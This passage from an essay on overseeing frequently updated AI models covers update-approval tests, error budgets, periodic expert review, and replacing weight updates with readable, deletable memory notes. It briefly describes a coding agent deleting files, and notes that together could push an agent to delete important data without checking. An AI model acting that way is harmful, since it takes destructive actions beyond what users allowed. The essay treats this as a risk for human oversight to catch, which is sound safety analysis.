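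The conditions in which a model is used may also change. An old suite of coding tasks becomes a worse measure of how well a model handles new programming tools, and users may change how they work because of the model. Feng and colleagues simulated a case where the ranking of versions kept shifting over time, so that a bad update could look good for a while. Even their strict policy then did badly, and the model it approved was right 63% of the time at the end, compared with 77% for the original. A company can reduce this problem by leaving a small, random share of its users on the fixed checkpoint, so that both versions face the same current tasks. With this comparison, Cursor could have seen Composer's editing rate fall relative to the old version. But those users would miss out on any real improvements.

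Frequent testing also gives errors more chances to occur. If a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates, and training produces 20 such updates, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Feng and colleagues deal with this by giving the procedure an error budget. Each test uses up part of the budget, and the company gets that part back after a set number of rounds. If it never got any back, the tests would eventually become so strict that they approved almost nothing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such methods keep their promised error rate only if the data comes from the same source and doesn't change over time. A model that learns from its users will rarely meet that condition.

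For these reasons, Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic policy can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts carry out a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. On a five-hour cycle, there would be about 3,500 updates between thorough reviews two years apart, which seems far too many. A monthly review would reduce that to 144, and the team of five could spend its 600 hours on the month's total change instead of dividing them among updates too small to judge.

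The company shouldn't rely on outsiders to notice a slow decline. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of harmful incidents can't capture gradual deterioration, because such deterioration doesn't count as a reportable event. Similarly, users of a coding agent may complain when it deletes a file, but they are unlikely to report that it has become slightly less helpful since last month.

### Fixed weights and readable memory

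An AI developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping the weights fixed between major releases and letting the model learn quickly through stored memory instead. For example, if a programmer corrects how the model uses an employer's internal software, the model saves a note and consults it next time. People review the weights once, before each major release.

China's medical regulator does not allow devices to learn while they are in use, and it requires that the same input always produce the same result. A model with fixed weights and stored notes could meet that standard if the notes counted as part of the input, though a regulator might not accept that interpretation.

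The main advantage of a note is that someone can delete it, after which it no longer directly affects the model's answers. If a company finds that it trained a model on misleading interactions, it can't remove their influence from the weights in the same way, and may have to restore an old checkpoint and lose everything the model has learned since. Notes also make it easier to find out why a model did something, because a reviewer can delete a note and see whether the behaviour goes away.

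Even if people can read the notes, most would get only an automated check. Users could still read their own notes when something seems wrong.

A reviewer could also approve every note and miss a problem, because notes that are harmless individually can have a bad effect together. One note might record that a user dislikes warnings, and another that the user wants the agent to finish tasks without asking questions. Together they could make the agent more likely to delete something important without checking first. If the company tested the model with an empty memory before release, it knows little about how the model behaves after a year of notes, so it should also test the model with large, realistic collections of them. Notes shared across an organisation need even more scrutiny because, like a change to the weights, they can affect many people at once.

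The other objection is that notes can't replace all the learning that happens in the weights. Notes are good for facts and preferences, such as which test command a project uses, but they seem less suited to skills that depend on many small adjustments, such as judging when an edit is worth suggesting. Each note the model reads also takes up input space and some computing time. Fixed weights can also become outdated. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that changes in patients and clinical practice gradually make a static model less accurate.

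How much a company loses by keeping its model's weights fixed between reviewed releases therefore depends on what it wants the model to learn. It has little reason to retrain a shared model every five hours to teach it one customer's coding conventions, since a note could do this and the customer could read it. Cursor's measured gains came from general improvements to the model, and notes would probably not have produced most of them. With fixed weights, Cursor would have to wait for the next reviewed release to get such gains.
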